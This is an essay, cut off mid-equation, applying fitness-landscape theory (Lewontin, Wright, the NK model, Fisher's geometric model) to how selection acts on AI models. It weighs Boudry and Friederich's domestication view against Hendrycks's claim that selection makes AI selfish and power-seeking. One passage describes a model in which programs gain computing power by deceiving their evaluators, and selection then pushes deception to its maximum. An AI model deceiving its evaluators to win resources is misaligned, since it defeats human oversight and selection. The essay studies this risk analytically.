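# Whether small changes to AI models bring small changes in success: fitness landscapes, neural networks and gradual Darwinian change

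## What a smooth fitness landscape is and why gradual selection needs one

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible variant of a thing and places similar variants near each other. A variant's fitness is how well it survives, spreads and serves as the starting point for later variants, compared with its rivals. The landscape is smooth where neighbouring variants have nearly the same fitness, and rugged where fitness rises and falls sharply from one neighbour to the next. Biologists have used the idea since the 1930s, mostly to ask how natural selection could produce anything as intricate as an eye when it can only favour variants that do slightly better now.

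The same question arises for artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers create variation when they copy models, train them a little further, blend two of them, or train new ones with a modified recipe. Selection follows as users and other developers adopt some of the results and ignore the rest. Whether this process can build up good qualities gradually depends on the shape of the landscape. If a small change to a model usually makes a small change in how well it competes, selection could accumulate improvements in roughly the way it does among organisms. It is hard to see how selection could accumulate anything if small changes have large and erratic effects. The qualities of successful models would then have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the people who design them. The theory behind this contrast comes from evolutionary biology and its philosophy, and most of it predates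 modern AI.

### Continuity and quasi-independence

In *Adaptation*, a *Scientific American* article, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1978) began from three principles: individuals of a species differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. He held that these are enough for evolution to occur but predict nothing about adaptation, the improving fit between an organism and the problems its surroundings pose. He imagined 100 insects that live on a fixed supply of food. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread through the whole population because its carriers outbreed the others, but the food still supports only 100 adults, so the extra young die. Selection has transformed the population, but it is unclear that any insect is better off.

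Biologists usually explain adaptation part by part, as an engineer might, by saying that a bone is built for speed or a fin for steering. This assumes that one part can improve while everything else stays roughly the same. Lewontin recognized that this assumption is fragile. Longer leg bones may help a zebra run faster, but they may also break more easily or take more energy to grow, and the extra speed may matter little if lions mostly catch old and injured zebras. Still, unrelated lines of descent have evolved similar ways of moving through water, such as the fins of fish, the flukes of whales, the paddles of penguins and the flattened bodies of sea snakes, so part-by-part improvement must be possible.

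Lewontin argued that adaptive evolution is possible only if two conditions hold. The first is continuity, which means that a small change in a characteristic makes only a small change in the organism's relations with its surroundings. For example, a very slight change in the shape of a fin cannot suddenly stop mates from recognising each other or attract a new predator. The second is quasi-independence, which means that a characteristic can change in many alternative ways, at least some of which improve it without spoiling other characteristics.

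This argument starts from the fact that organisms fit their surroundings and works back to the conditions that must have made this possible. That is reasonable for organisms but not for AI models, because whether selection has adapted models gradually is the point in dispute, so their continuity has to be measured.

### Wright's landscape

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the picture of peaks and valleys at a congress of geneticists in 1932. Pigliucci (2008) revisits that paper in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*. Wright calculated that even a modest estimate of the number of genes, with a few versions of each, allows more combinations than there are particles in the universe, so any real population contains only a tiny fraction of them. He arranged the combinations so that neighbours differ by one gene. In a diagram of 32 combinations, each has five neighbours and ten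 others two steps away. He then drew the combinations as a contour map, with height representing fitness.

Wright observed that on a rugged map, "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak". To reach a higher peak, the species would first have to cross a valley of lower fitness, which selection does not favour. Wright saw getting from lower to higher peaks as the central problem of evolution. He proposed that a species breaks up into small local groups, that chance events can move a small group off its peak, and that a group landing on a better slope will climb it and spread. More than seventy years later, according to Pigliucci, biologists were still arguing about how often this happens.

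Pigliucci thinks the picture has misled people. Wright himself estimated that an accurate map would need about 9,000 dimensions, where intuitions about hills in two dimensions may be worthless. Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith (2008), in *Adaptationism and the adaptive landscape*, keep the picture but add warnings, two of which apply directly to AI. First, two variants can look alike but be many mutations apart, so the distance between them has to reflect how one variant actually gives rise to another. Second, the landscape itself changes. Most organisms compete with other organisms, so the height of any point depends on where the others are, and Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith compare the landscape to a waterbed. An AI model that leads its field this year may be far behind next year without having changed, so any test of smoothness has to compare variants that face the same rivals.

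### Godfrey-Smith's measure of continuity

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats continuity as one of several scales on which populations differ. He places populations in a space with an axis for each property that affects what selection can do, instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. Paradigm Darwinian populations score high on these axes, and selection can build complex adaptations in them step by step. Other populations are Darwinian only in a minimal sense: they have variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, but selection may build nothing complex in them. Marginal cases lie further out and undergo only something like change by natural selection.

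O'Connor's (2012) book review, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes the main axes. H is the fidelity of heredity, meaning how reliably offspring resemble their parents. V is the abundance of variation. α is the degree to which individuals' reproductive success depends on competition with each other. S is the degree to which differences in success come from individuals' intrinsic character rather than from luck or location. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it can reproduce, the difference in their success is not due to their character.

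C is the continuity of the landscape. It is high when small changes in characteristics bring similarly small changes in fitness, and low when they bring large ones. Burian (2010), in another review titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes the paradigm case as one in which most changes to individuals make only incremental differences to fitness. A set of reviews with Godfrey-Smith's replies, also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), briefly describes what goes wrong when H, S or C is very low. With very low H, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than they can accumulate. With very low S, selection is practically random. With very low C, no path leads uphill to the best arrangements, so populations get stuck on poor ones.

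Selection helps produce new traits by spreading the variants from which they can arise. Godfrey-Smith gives an example in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of his textbook on the philosophy of biology, in reply to the common complaint that selection only filters the variants mutation makes. Suppose a set of genes X lacks a single mutation that would complete an eye. If one animal in a million carries X, the mutation can complete the eye only in that animal. If X is useful for some other reason and spreads through the whole population, the mutation can complete the eye in any of a million animals. Selection has made the eye far more likely without any foresight. This must happen again and again, with every intermediate useful when it appears. C matters because the close relatives of a good variant on a smooth landscape are mostly good too, and some are slightly better, whereas on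 a rugged landscape the usefulness of X is little guide to whether the variants next to it are useful.

O'Connor doubts that one number can capture how smooth a landscape is. A landscape that is moderately smooth throughout and one that is half flat and half jagged could have the same C, because C is an average, though selection would behave quite differently on them. For example, if every small change shifts fitness by 5 per cent in one population, while in another half the changes do nothing and half shift it by 10 per cent, the average is 5 per cent in each. Godfrey-Smith expected this sort of objection, and he proposes using coarser scores (high, intermediate and low, or perhaps just high and low) and treating the space as an aid to thinking. O'Connor answers that coarser scores do not help, since it is not obvious which of her two landscapes should count as high. She seems right about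 that, and her objection matters for AI because a model may respond smoothly to most changes and sharply to a few. It is most important to know how the response varies between changes, and a single verdict of "smooth" or "rugged" would hide this.

### How interactions between changes make valleys

Ruggedness has a source, which biologists call epistasis: the effect of one change depends on which other changes are present. Two genes are enough to show it. Let each come in an old version, a or b, and a new version, A or B, with these fitnesses:

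| | with b | with B |
|---|---|---|
| with a | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| with A | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Starting from ab, the change to A alone or to B alone lowers fitness by 0.1. If the effects simply added up, AB would have a fitness of 0.8. Its fitness is 1.2, and the difference of 0.4 is the epistasis. The change to A lowers fitness when it occurs next to b but raises it from 0.9 to 1.2 next to B. So ab and AB are both peaks, with a valley between them whichever gene changes first. The technical name for this pattern is reciprocal sign epistasis, which *Graph-based representations in modern protein science* identifies as what allows a landscape to have more than one peak.

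A population can still cross a valley. Suppose each gene mutates once in 10,000 births, in organisms that reproduce without sex. Both genes will mutate in the same birth about once in 100 million births, but AB arises more often in two steps. Mutation keeps producing Ab and aB individuals, and with a disadvantage of 10 per cent, each type makes up about one in a thousand of the population. One more mutation in either type gives AB, which happens about once in five million births. A population of billions of bacteria will cross such a valley almost at once, while a population of a few thousand animals may take a thousand generations or more. The wait grows steeply when three, four or five changes must occur together before any of them is beneficial.

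### The NK model

To see what happens with many genes, Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators devised a family of artificial landscapes in the late 1980s, in which the experimenter sets the amount of epistasis by hand. A genome is a row of N genes, each either 0 or 1. Every gene makes a contribution to fitness, and the fitness of the whole is the average of the contributions:

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

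A gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other genes. The model assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to each of the 2^(K+1) combinations of those states. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, a recent review, therefore describes K as controlling the degree of epistasis.

When K = 0, no gene affects any other, so each gene has a better state and a worse one regardless of the rest. Changing one gene alters only one of the N contributions to fitness. In a genome of ten genes, no single change can move fitness by more than 0.1. The landscape has one peak, and a population can reach it from anywhere by changing one gene at a time without ever losing fitness. *Models of Extinction* calls this a Fujiyama landscape, after the smooth cone of Mount Fuji.

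At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every gene depends on every other. Changing any one of them redraws all the contributions, so the new fitness is independent of the old. *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013) gives a short argument for the number of peaks. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours. Since the fitnesses are independent random numbers, a given genotype is as likely to be the fittest as any of its neighbours, so it has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a peak. There are 2^N genotypes, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). For ten genes that is 1,024/11, or about 93, and for twenty it is nearly 50,000.

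The formula also gives something close to a numerical version of C. Two genotypes that differ in one gene have, on average, the same fitness contributions from all but K + 1 of their N genes, so the correlation between their fitnesses is 1 − (K + 1)/N. With ten genes, the correlation is 0.9 at K = 0, 0.5 at K = 4 and zero at K = 9.

When correlation is lost, a population climbing one of these landscapes stops sooner and at a lower peak. With 1,000 genes and a random starting point, about half the genes are in the worse state at K = 0, and the population improves some 500 times before it reaches the top. At K = 999, each improvement is a random pick from the better variants, so it cuts the share of variants that are better still by about half. After ten or fewer improvements, none of the 1,000 neighbours is likely to be better, and the climb ends. The single peak at K = 0 has a fitness of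 about 0.67, because each gene takes the better of two random numbers. A typical peak at K = 999 reaches only about 0.53, because fitness there is the average of 1,000 unrelated random numbers, which stays close to 0.5.

On a fully random landscape, as *Predicting the Evolution of Sex on Complex Fitness Landscapes* points out, a mutant's fitness is independent of its parent's. A mutant may share 999 of its 1,000 genes with its parent, and so inherit almost all of its traits, without inheriting its fitness. Selection can still favour the fittest individuals, but their mutant offspring are no more likely to be fit than the mutant offspring of less fit individuals.

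An NK model shows what follows from a given amount of epistasis, but we need experiments to find out how much epistasis real landscapes have and how rugged they are. The model assigns fitness values at random, whereas real fitness depends on chemistry, behaviour and ecology. Some biological landscapes have turned out to be climbable even though they are rugged.

### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published an older model that varies the size of the step on a perfectly smooth landscape, whereas the NK model varies the ruggedness and changes one gene at each step. In Fisher's model, an organism with n traits is a point in a space of n dimensions. One point in that space is ideal, and fitness falls off evenly with distance from it. The organism is at a distance z from the ideal, and a mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction. Fisher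 asked how likely the mutation is to bring the organism closer to the ideal.

If θ is the angle between the direction of the mutation and the direction of the ideal point, the square of the new distance is z² − 2zr cos θ + r². This is smaller than z² only if cos θ is greater than r/2z. In a space of many dimensions most random directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, and cos θ follows, to a good approximation, a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. So the chance that the mutation helps is

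1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, the share of it that lies below a given value. When the expression in brackets is 0.1 the chance is about 46 per cent. At 1 it is 16 per cent, and at 2 it is only 2 per cent. With 100 traits, these values correspond to steps of 2, 20 and 40 per cent of the distance to the ideal. With 10,000 traits, the step of 2 per cent already has the 16 per cent chance, because there are so many more ways to go wrong.

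On a landscape with no valleys, very small random changes therefore help almost half the time, and large ones almost never. But the geneticist Motoo Kimura later pointed out that a tiny advantage is easily lost by chance while few individuals carry it, and he concluded that medium-sized changes contribute most to adaptation. Fisher's reason for preferring small steps still holds, but it depends entirely on the landscape being smooth. On the random landscape at K = N − 1, the smallest possible step is no more likely to help than the largest.

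### What changes when an AI model changes

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, long calculations that take in text and give a probability for every possible next piece of text. The calculation contains adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them, and what the model can do depends on their values. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on real text, and measures how far its predictions were from what came next. This error is called the loss. For each weight, the computer then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the predictions become good.

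Long initial training on a broad collection of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as medical questions with good answers. It usually changes the model's weights only modestly and costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Many fine-tuned models can descend from one base model, a little like breeds from a common stock.

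"A small change to a model" is therefore ambiguous, in the way Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith warn about. It may mean a small change to the weights, as in light fine-tuning, or a small change to the recipe, meaning the training data, the layout of the network and the training settings. If a developer changes one part of the recipe and trains again from new random weights, the new model is close to the old one in recipe but may be very far from it in weights. These two measures of closeness give two different landscapes, and one may be smooth where the other is not.

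The loss gives a landscape too, with a value for every setting of the weights, and training is a descent over it. Training works only because the loss changes fairly smoothly when the weights change by the small amounts used in each step. This doesn't establish that models have a smooth fitness landscape, because several steps separate loss from fitness. Loss measures error in predicting text, and very few people have ever picked a model for its loss.

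### From a change to success

A change to a model's recipe or weights alters its behaviour, meaning what it writes or does in response to a given request. The change in behaviour alters its capability, the range of tasks at which it succeeds. The change in capability then alters its competitive success, meaning how many people use the model, copy it, or build the next one from it.

Biology has a shorter chain of the same kind. Pigliucci's 2012 book chapter *Landscapes, Surfaces, and Morphospaces* splits the route from genes to fitness into two mappings, one from genes to bodily characteristics and another from those characteristics to fitness. Researchers have rarely managed to trace both. They have come close with short RNA molecules, where the first mapping is very uneven. A two-letter alphabet allows about a billion sequences of 30 letters, and these fold into about 220,000 shapes with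 one pair of letters but only about 1,000 with another. Many changes to the sequence must therefore leave the shape unchanged, while others alter it. Studying only how fitness depends on shape would not reveal this.

A change to a model's weights affects its fitness by changing its behaviour and then its capability, and the sensitivities of these steps multiply. Even if behaviour responds gently to the weights and capability responds gently to behaviour, fitness may jump, because buyers who all want the best model may abandon a product over a one per cent difference. But if buyers cannot tell two models apart, or stay with whatever came installed, real improvements bring no extra use and selection cannot favour them. A chain with such a link between capability and fitness could produce a landscape like O'Connor's, which is half flat and half jagged.

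A small change can have an abrupt effect between weights and behaviour, between behaviour and capability, or between capability and success. A network's probabilities may shift only slightly when its weights do, but a program that always picks the likeliest next word will switch words when the top two candidates change places, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from the new word. Capability can jump if a task gives no credit until every part of the answer is right. Success can jump because of customers' habits or the structure of a market. Evidence that one of these links is smooth doesn't show that the others are. For example, showing that the loss stays low all the way between two networks doesn't show whether anybody would switch from one to the other.

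### Step size, smoothness and direction

People arguing about whether AI models evolve tend to confuse the size of developers' steps, how smoothly success responds to a step, and whether anyone chose the step expecting it to help. These vary independently. In Fisher's model, large steps fail on a perfectly smooth landscape, and in the NK model at high K, even the smallest possible steps fail on a rugged one. Neural networks are trained in tiny steps that are all directed, because the computer calculates which way the loss falls before it changes the network. An engineer who replaces a network's whole layout takes a very large, directed step. Some biologists have also argued for large, undirected steps. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* mentions "hopeful monsters", big genetic changes that throw an organism to a distant random point from which it might find a higher peak, and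 ranks them as the least accepted of the proposed ways to escape low peaks.

Fisher's percentages hold for random changes. Applied naively to a network of ten billion weights, as if every weight mattered equally, his formula gives a random change a 16 per cent chance of helping when its size is one fifty-thousandth of the distance to the ideal. A change that points the right way can be far larger and still help. Godfrey-Smith notes in his textbook chapter that selection can still operate where variation already leans towards useful traits, and that neither Darwin's summary of natural selection nor Lewontin's requires new variants to appear at random. But he counts undirected variation as one of several features that make a process more Darwinian.

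The observation that AI development moves by leaps describes the size of the changes developers make. Developers can make large changes as easily on a smooth fitness landscape as on a rugged one, and the record of those changes will look much the same in either case. To tell which kind of landscape it is, someone has to make a small change to a model and measure how its success changes.

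## The view that AI changes by leaps and by design

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) think AI development is far from a typical case of evolution by natural selection. Their article, *The Selfish Machine*, responds to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between companies puts AI systems under natural selection, and that this selection will make them selfish and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's minimal conditions: models differ, some succeed more than others, and later ones inherit features from earlier ones. But a population can meet these conditions and still score low on Godfrey-Smith's other scales, such as the smoothness of its fitness landscape.

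In organisms, new variants usually begin with copying errors. After proofreading and repair, cells like ours generally make no more than about one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy. Boudry and Friederich find it unclear where the corresponding variation in AI would come from. Computers make copying errors too, but designers may introduce most changes on purpose, and those changes may be much larger than a change to one letter of DNA.

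Engineers can make large changes succeed because they can partly predict the results. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aircraft design, which relies partly on trial and error and partly on an explicit understanding of aerodynamics. They suggest that AI development may likewise proceed by "wholesale replacements" and large leaps, whether human engineers or self-improving AI systems do the designing. Paradigm Darwinian evolution, by contrast, mostly moves across its fitness landscape gradually, through small variations and recombinations.

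Developers also copy their rivals. Animals inherit almost all their genes from their parents, so their ancestry forms a branching tree, but a new AI model may combine ideas from many unrelated predecessors. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection has less influence as lineages mix in this way, though they acknowledge that bacteria also swap genes across lineages.

People also use foresight when they choose which models to keep, and Boudry and Friederich consider this its more important role. They regard today's AI systems as domesticated, in the sense that people decide which ones to develop and release, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Selection still operates on dogs, but it spreads the traits breeders want.

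### Whether leaps imply a rugged landscape

The argument is persuasive mainly because it combines leaps with foresight. In Fisher's model, an organism with 100 traits has a 2 per cent chance of improving if it takes a random step equal to 40 per cent of its distance from the ideal. A lineage that regularly improves by steps of that size must either discard about fifty failures for each success or take steps biased towards improvement. AI developers test many ideas in cheap trial runs, but hardly anyone could afford to train fifty full-sized models and discard forty-nine. So if AI does advance by leaps, that is good evidence that its variation is directed.

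It is not evidence of a rugged landscape, because Fisher's landscape is smooth. Boudry and Friederich do not measure AI's landscape or claim that it is rugged.

Boudry and Friederich's own footnote shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to the size of its effect. A single mutation in a hox gene, one of the genes that tell an embryo's cells where in the body they are, can give an animal an extra limb. Organisms also occasionally duplicate a whole chromosome in one generation, though this is not typical. So in paradigm evolution the genetic change is usually small, but the bodily change may be large. The reverse can happen in AI. A developer who repeats a training run from new random weights changes almost every weight in the network, but may end up with a model that users cannot tell from the old one.

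If anything, borrowing across lineages suggests that the fitness landscape is smooth. A component that improves one company's model will improve another's only if its effect does not depend too much on the rest of the recipe. On an NK landscape with high K, a gene useful in one genome is no more likely than any other to be useful in a different one, so borrowing would mostly fail. Frequent successful borrowing would make it harder to trace lines of descent, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but it would also suggest that epistasis between components is fairly weak.

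Boudry and Friederich concede that neural networks are opaque and often behave in ways their makers did not expect, which weakens the part of their case that rests on engineers' foresight. If this gets worse, they write, developers will in a sense return to an earlier stage of engineering, like breeders who knew nothing of genes and whose new potato varieties sometimes turned out poisonous. Plant breeders still irradiate seeds to cause random mutations and see what grows. Developers in this position would still choose deliberately which models to keep, but they would know less in advance about which changes would help.

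### How large the steps have been

Google's models change by leaps between families and by descent with modification within them. According to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is not a modification or fine-tune of any earlier model. But Google based every later model in the family on it, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a second summary with the same title, Google describes the same pattern for the Gemma 4 family. The leaps may be smaller than they look, because a model with entirely new weights can have nearly the same recipe as its predecessor. Google doesn't publish enough of its recipes for outsiders to check.

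Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about recipes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small Transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, and swapped one component at a time to estimate how much each innovation reduced the computation needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps changed efficiency by a factor of less than two, and some made almost no difference.

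Two changes mattered far more. The first was the move to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The second was a new rule for dividing a training budget between a larger network and more text. An influential rule from 2020 had put too much of the budget into size, and a 2022 correction increased network size and the amount of text equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2023's models, the first change made training 352 times as efficient and the second 3.7 times, out of a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Because successive gains multiply, their shares are compared using logarithms, and by that measure these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The figures are extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million weights, and they depend heavily on how fast LSTMs improve with size.

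This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that AI progresses by leaps, at least for recipes. But the second change only adjusted the balance between two quantities that developers were already choosing, which is hardly a leap in design, and its benefit grew gradually with the size of the budget. The Transformer's benefit also depended on scale. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computation to reach one fairly easy target, 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and an estimated 77 times as much at the budgets of 2017. A researcher with a small budget could have taken the Transformer for a modest improvement. So the height of a point on the landscape depends on how much computing power the developer has.

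The same experiments show some epistasis. At the small scale tested, all the innovations together would have made training 21.7 times as efficient as with the LSTM if their effects multiplied, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Each innovation therefore adds less when the others are present. This makes the slope less steep near the top, but it creates no valley unless some innovation becomes harmful when combined with others, as A is harmful next to b in the earlier two-gene example.

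However, Gundlach and colleagues chose innovations that had already succeeded, so their list leaves out small changes that ruin a model. They probably found one such change themselves. Developers usually train Transformers with Adam, a method that adapts the size of the adjustment to each weight. When Gundlach and colleagues used a plainer method, SGD, they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer if each adjustment drew on more than 128 pieces of text. But they also cite other researchers who brought SGD's performance close to Adam's by choosing the other settings well, so the failure probably depended on a particular combination of settings. Training efficiency is also only an indirect measure of competitive success.

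### Selection with random mutation

A mathematical model from April 2026 drops random mutation altogether and asks what selection does when AI systems design their own successors. It starts from a standard model in biology. Let yₙ(t) be the number of individuals of type n in generation t, let fₙ be the average number of offspring each of them has, and let Qₘₙ be the probability that an offspring of type n turns out to be of type m. Then

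yₘ(t+1) = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t)

where the sum runs over all types. Dividing by the total gives each type's share of the population.

Suppose individuals of one type have 2 offspring each, individuals of another have 1, and a tenth of each type's offspring mutate into the other type. Whatever the starting mixture, the population settles at about 82 per cent of the fitter type and 18 per cent of the other, and then grows 1.82-fold each generation. The starting mixture has no lasting effect on these figures because mutations run in both directions, so neither type is ever permanently lost.

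Random mutation also has a cost, which depends on the shape of the landscape. Consider organisms with d traits and a single fitness peak of height f₀. Fitness falls off from the peak as a bell curve of variance s² in each trait, and mutation shifts each trait at random with variance σ². Let ν = σ²/s², which compares the spread of mutations with the breadth of the peak. The population settles into a cloud around the peak, and the cloud's variance in each trait, as a multiple of s², is

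k = (ν + √(ν² + 4ν)) / 2

The population then grows in each generation by a factor of

λ = f₀ / (1 + k)^(d/2)

With ν = 0.01, a typical mutation shifts each trait by a tenth of the breadth of the peak, and k is about 0.105. With two traits, the growth rate is 1/1.105 of the peak fitness, or about 90 per cent. With 200 traits, it is (1/1.105)^100 of the peak fitness, or less than 0.01 per cent. Mutations in each trait lower the growth rate only a little, but hardly any individual is close to the ideal in all 200 at once.

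A second peak with ten times the variance has ν = 0.001. With two traits, its growth rate is 97 per cent of peak fitness, barely better than for the narrow peak. With 200 traits it is about 4 per cent, some 900 times the fraction for the narrow peak. With that many traits, a population on the broad peak would grow faster even if that peak were a hundred times lower. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. Randomly mutating populations tend to end up on the flatter parts of their landscape, so the smoothness around a successful organism is partly a result of selection as well as a condition for it. A designer who changes only a few chosen traits avoids most of this loss of growth, and so has less reason to favour the flatter parts.

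### Selection among programs that design their successors

The 2026 model replaces mutation with a tree of possible programs. The first program, at the root, designs several possible successors with given probabilities. Each of these designs further successors, and so on without end. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program gets. The tree's arrows run only from a program to its successors, so no lineage returns to an earlier point. Even an exact copy counts as a new point with the same fitness. In each generation, the successors completely replace their predecessors.

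Fitness does not have to rise in such a population. In the simplest bad case, every program designs a single successor half as fit as itself, so selection has no variants to act on and fitness falls towards zero. Fitness may still fail to rise when each program designs several successors, because a very fit program may be bad at designing others. Organisms are partly protected from this because most offspring are close copies of their parents and harmful mutations can be reversed.

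What matters in the long run is how well a program's descendants do. To measure this, start with one unit of program n, let Zₙ(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations, and take the s-th root. The value that this approaches as s grows is the lineage exponent:

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s)

The exponent is a lineage's average growth factor per generation, which equals the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness over time. For example, if that average fitness alternates between 1 and 4, the exponent is 2. Some lineages fluctuate in ever longer cycles, so their average growth factor never converges to a single value, and the model uses upper and lower limits instead.

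A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's whole lineage is part of the ancestor's. One worked example is a tree in which the root has a fitness of 1 and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The difference from the parent is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. After two generations the programs are these:

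| First step | Second step | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 1.75 | 2 |
| up | down | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| down | up | 0.75 | 1 |
| down | down | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The program with a fitness of 1.25 is fitter than the root was, and its descendants will multiply forever. But none of them can exceed a fitness of 1.5, so their share of the population shrinks towards zero. Only the lineage that has gone up at every step keeps the root's exponent of 2.

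Engineers have found the same gap between a program's own success and that of its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run code. The agents rewrite their own code, but their test scores did not match their potential for further improvement, so the system rates each agent by the pooled performance of all its descendants.

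### How keeping copies restores convergence

One remedy is to require that at least a fraction η of every program's offspring are as fit as it is, or fitter. This sets a lower limit on the population's long-run growth. If f* is the highest fitness reachable from the root, the geometric mean of the population's average fitness will eventually stay above any value less than ηf*. But the average may never settle. For example, suppose each program on a main line has a fitness of 1 and puts half its offspring into the next program on the line. The other half have a fitness of 0 or 1/2, in alternate generations. Programs with a fitness of 1/2 pass it on to half their offspring, and the rest get 0. The average fitness eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625 forever, with a geometric mean of 0.5, which equals ηf*.

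A stronger condition, called η-locking, does make fitness converge. At least a fraction η of each program's offspring must be locked copies of it, which have the same fitness and produce only more locked copies. If f* is finite and above zero, the average fitness of the population then approaches f*, and nearly all programs end up with fitness arbitrarily close to it.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose f* is 2 and η is 0.1, and call a program good if its fitness is above 1.95. The tree contains a good program, say with a fitness of 1.96, whose locked copies multiply by 1.96 in every generation. Programs that are not good multiply by at most 1.95. Good programs that are not locked may multiply by up to 2, but a tenth of their offspring join the good locked copies, so the remainder multiplies by at most 1.8. The good locked copies therefore outgrow everything else combined by at least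 half a per cent per generation, and their ratio to the rest rises at least 166-fold over 1,000 generations. The same reasoning works for any threshold closer to 2. If fitness has no upper limit, the proof fails, and useless programs can remain a large part of the population.

The proof does not require a smooth landscape, and the population converges even if successors are far better or far worse than their parents. This is possible because the model counts programs in fractions of a population that can be as small as one likes. Suppose that one new design in a billion has a fitness of 2, that all others have a fitness of 1, and that η is again a tenth. In the model, a billionth of the population has the better design immediately, and its locked copies make up nearly everything within about forty generations. A company that trains ten models a year would wait 100 million years, on average,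 for the first one. Locking would not shorten that wait, because it preserves good designs only after they are found. On a smooth landscape, the company could reach the design in steps, by building on designs that were already part of the way there.

Something like locking already exists. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), coding agents rewrite their own code and are tested on programming, while an archive keeps every agent found so far as a possible parent. A bad rewrite therefore does not destroy the design it came from, but unlike locked copies, the archived agents can still have modified offspring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to a 2026 *PNAS* paper about evolving AI, Boudry points out that people chose the tests, and he counts the system as domesticated.

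But human control of selection may not be enough to keep out unwanted traits. In one case in the 2026 model, a program can gain computing power by being useful or by deceiving the people who evaluate it. If the two contributions add up and each trait varies independently of the other, locking drives both to their maximum. This assumes a very strong form of Lewontin's quasi-independence, since deception can change without affecting usefulness. Still, the case shows that Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication is reassuring only if breeders can see the trait they want to remove.

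The model's programs also do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and they cannot adapt how they design successors to the state of the population. Because the model's tree only branches, programs cannot merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems, so the model excludes the borrowing that Boudry and Friederich consider typical of AI. The tree measures how similar two designs are only by their line of descent, so it cannot represent how smoothly fitness varies between similar designs.

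The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), another system of self-improving coding agents, includes a model that does define distances between agents. The model represents each agent as a row of zeros and ones and measures progress by how many positions still differ from an ideal agent. The contributions of the positions add up, as in the NK model with K = 0, so the landscape is smooth by assumption.

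## The view that evolution applies to AI however large the changes

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the paper to which Boudry and Friederich replied, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will shape AI whether or not anyone wants it to, because AI meets Lewontin's minimal conditions of variation, resemblance between generations and unequal success. He calls these conditions "all that is needed for Darwinism to take hold", and none of them concerns the size of the changes or the smoothness of the landscape. Others have since reached similar conclusions on different grounds. Three scientists writing in the journal *PNAS* in 2026 hold that directed changes and borrowed parts speed up evolution. The independent researcher Theodor Spiro holds that the landscape determines the pattern of successes and failures, no matter who or what makes the changes.

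### Hendrycks's minimal conditions

Hendrycks uses a very loose standard for resemblance. A new AI system meets it if its makers copied an earlier system, learned from it or were influenced by it in any way. Even a model trained from scratch counts, because its developers reuse network layouts, data and training environments that worked before. By this standard, car designs, legal systems and musical genres also evolve by natural selection, and Hendrycks lists all three as examples. But engineers can explain most features of a car without mentioning selection, so meeting the conditions doesn't show how much selection explains about a car or an AI model.

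Hendrycks assumes that a large change in AI will turn out to be many small ones, and doesn't show that selection can cope with large changes. He argues that later systems will resemble earlier ones even if AI changes quickly, because fast change consists of many iterations in a short time, each similar to the one before. For example, developers patch web browsers every week and change them more deeply from year to year. He expects AI systems that edit their own code to make hundreds or thousands of modifications an hour, and perhaps to go through billions of generations in a human lifetime. His assumption is plausible for agents that rewrite their own code but less so for a company that spends months training each new base model.

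Hendrycks justifies the conditions with the Price equation, which splits the change in the average of any trait over one generation into two parts. If z is the trait, w is fitness and a bar marks an average, then

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

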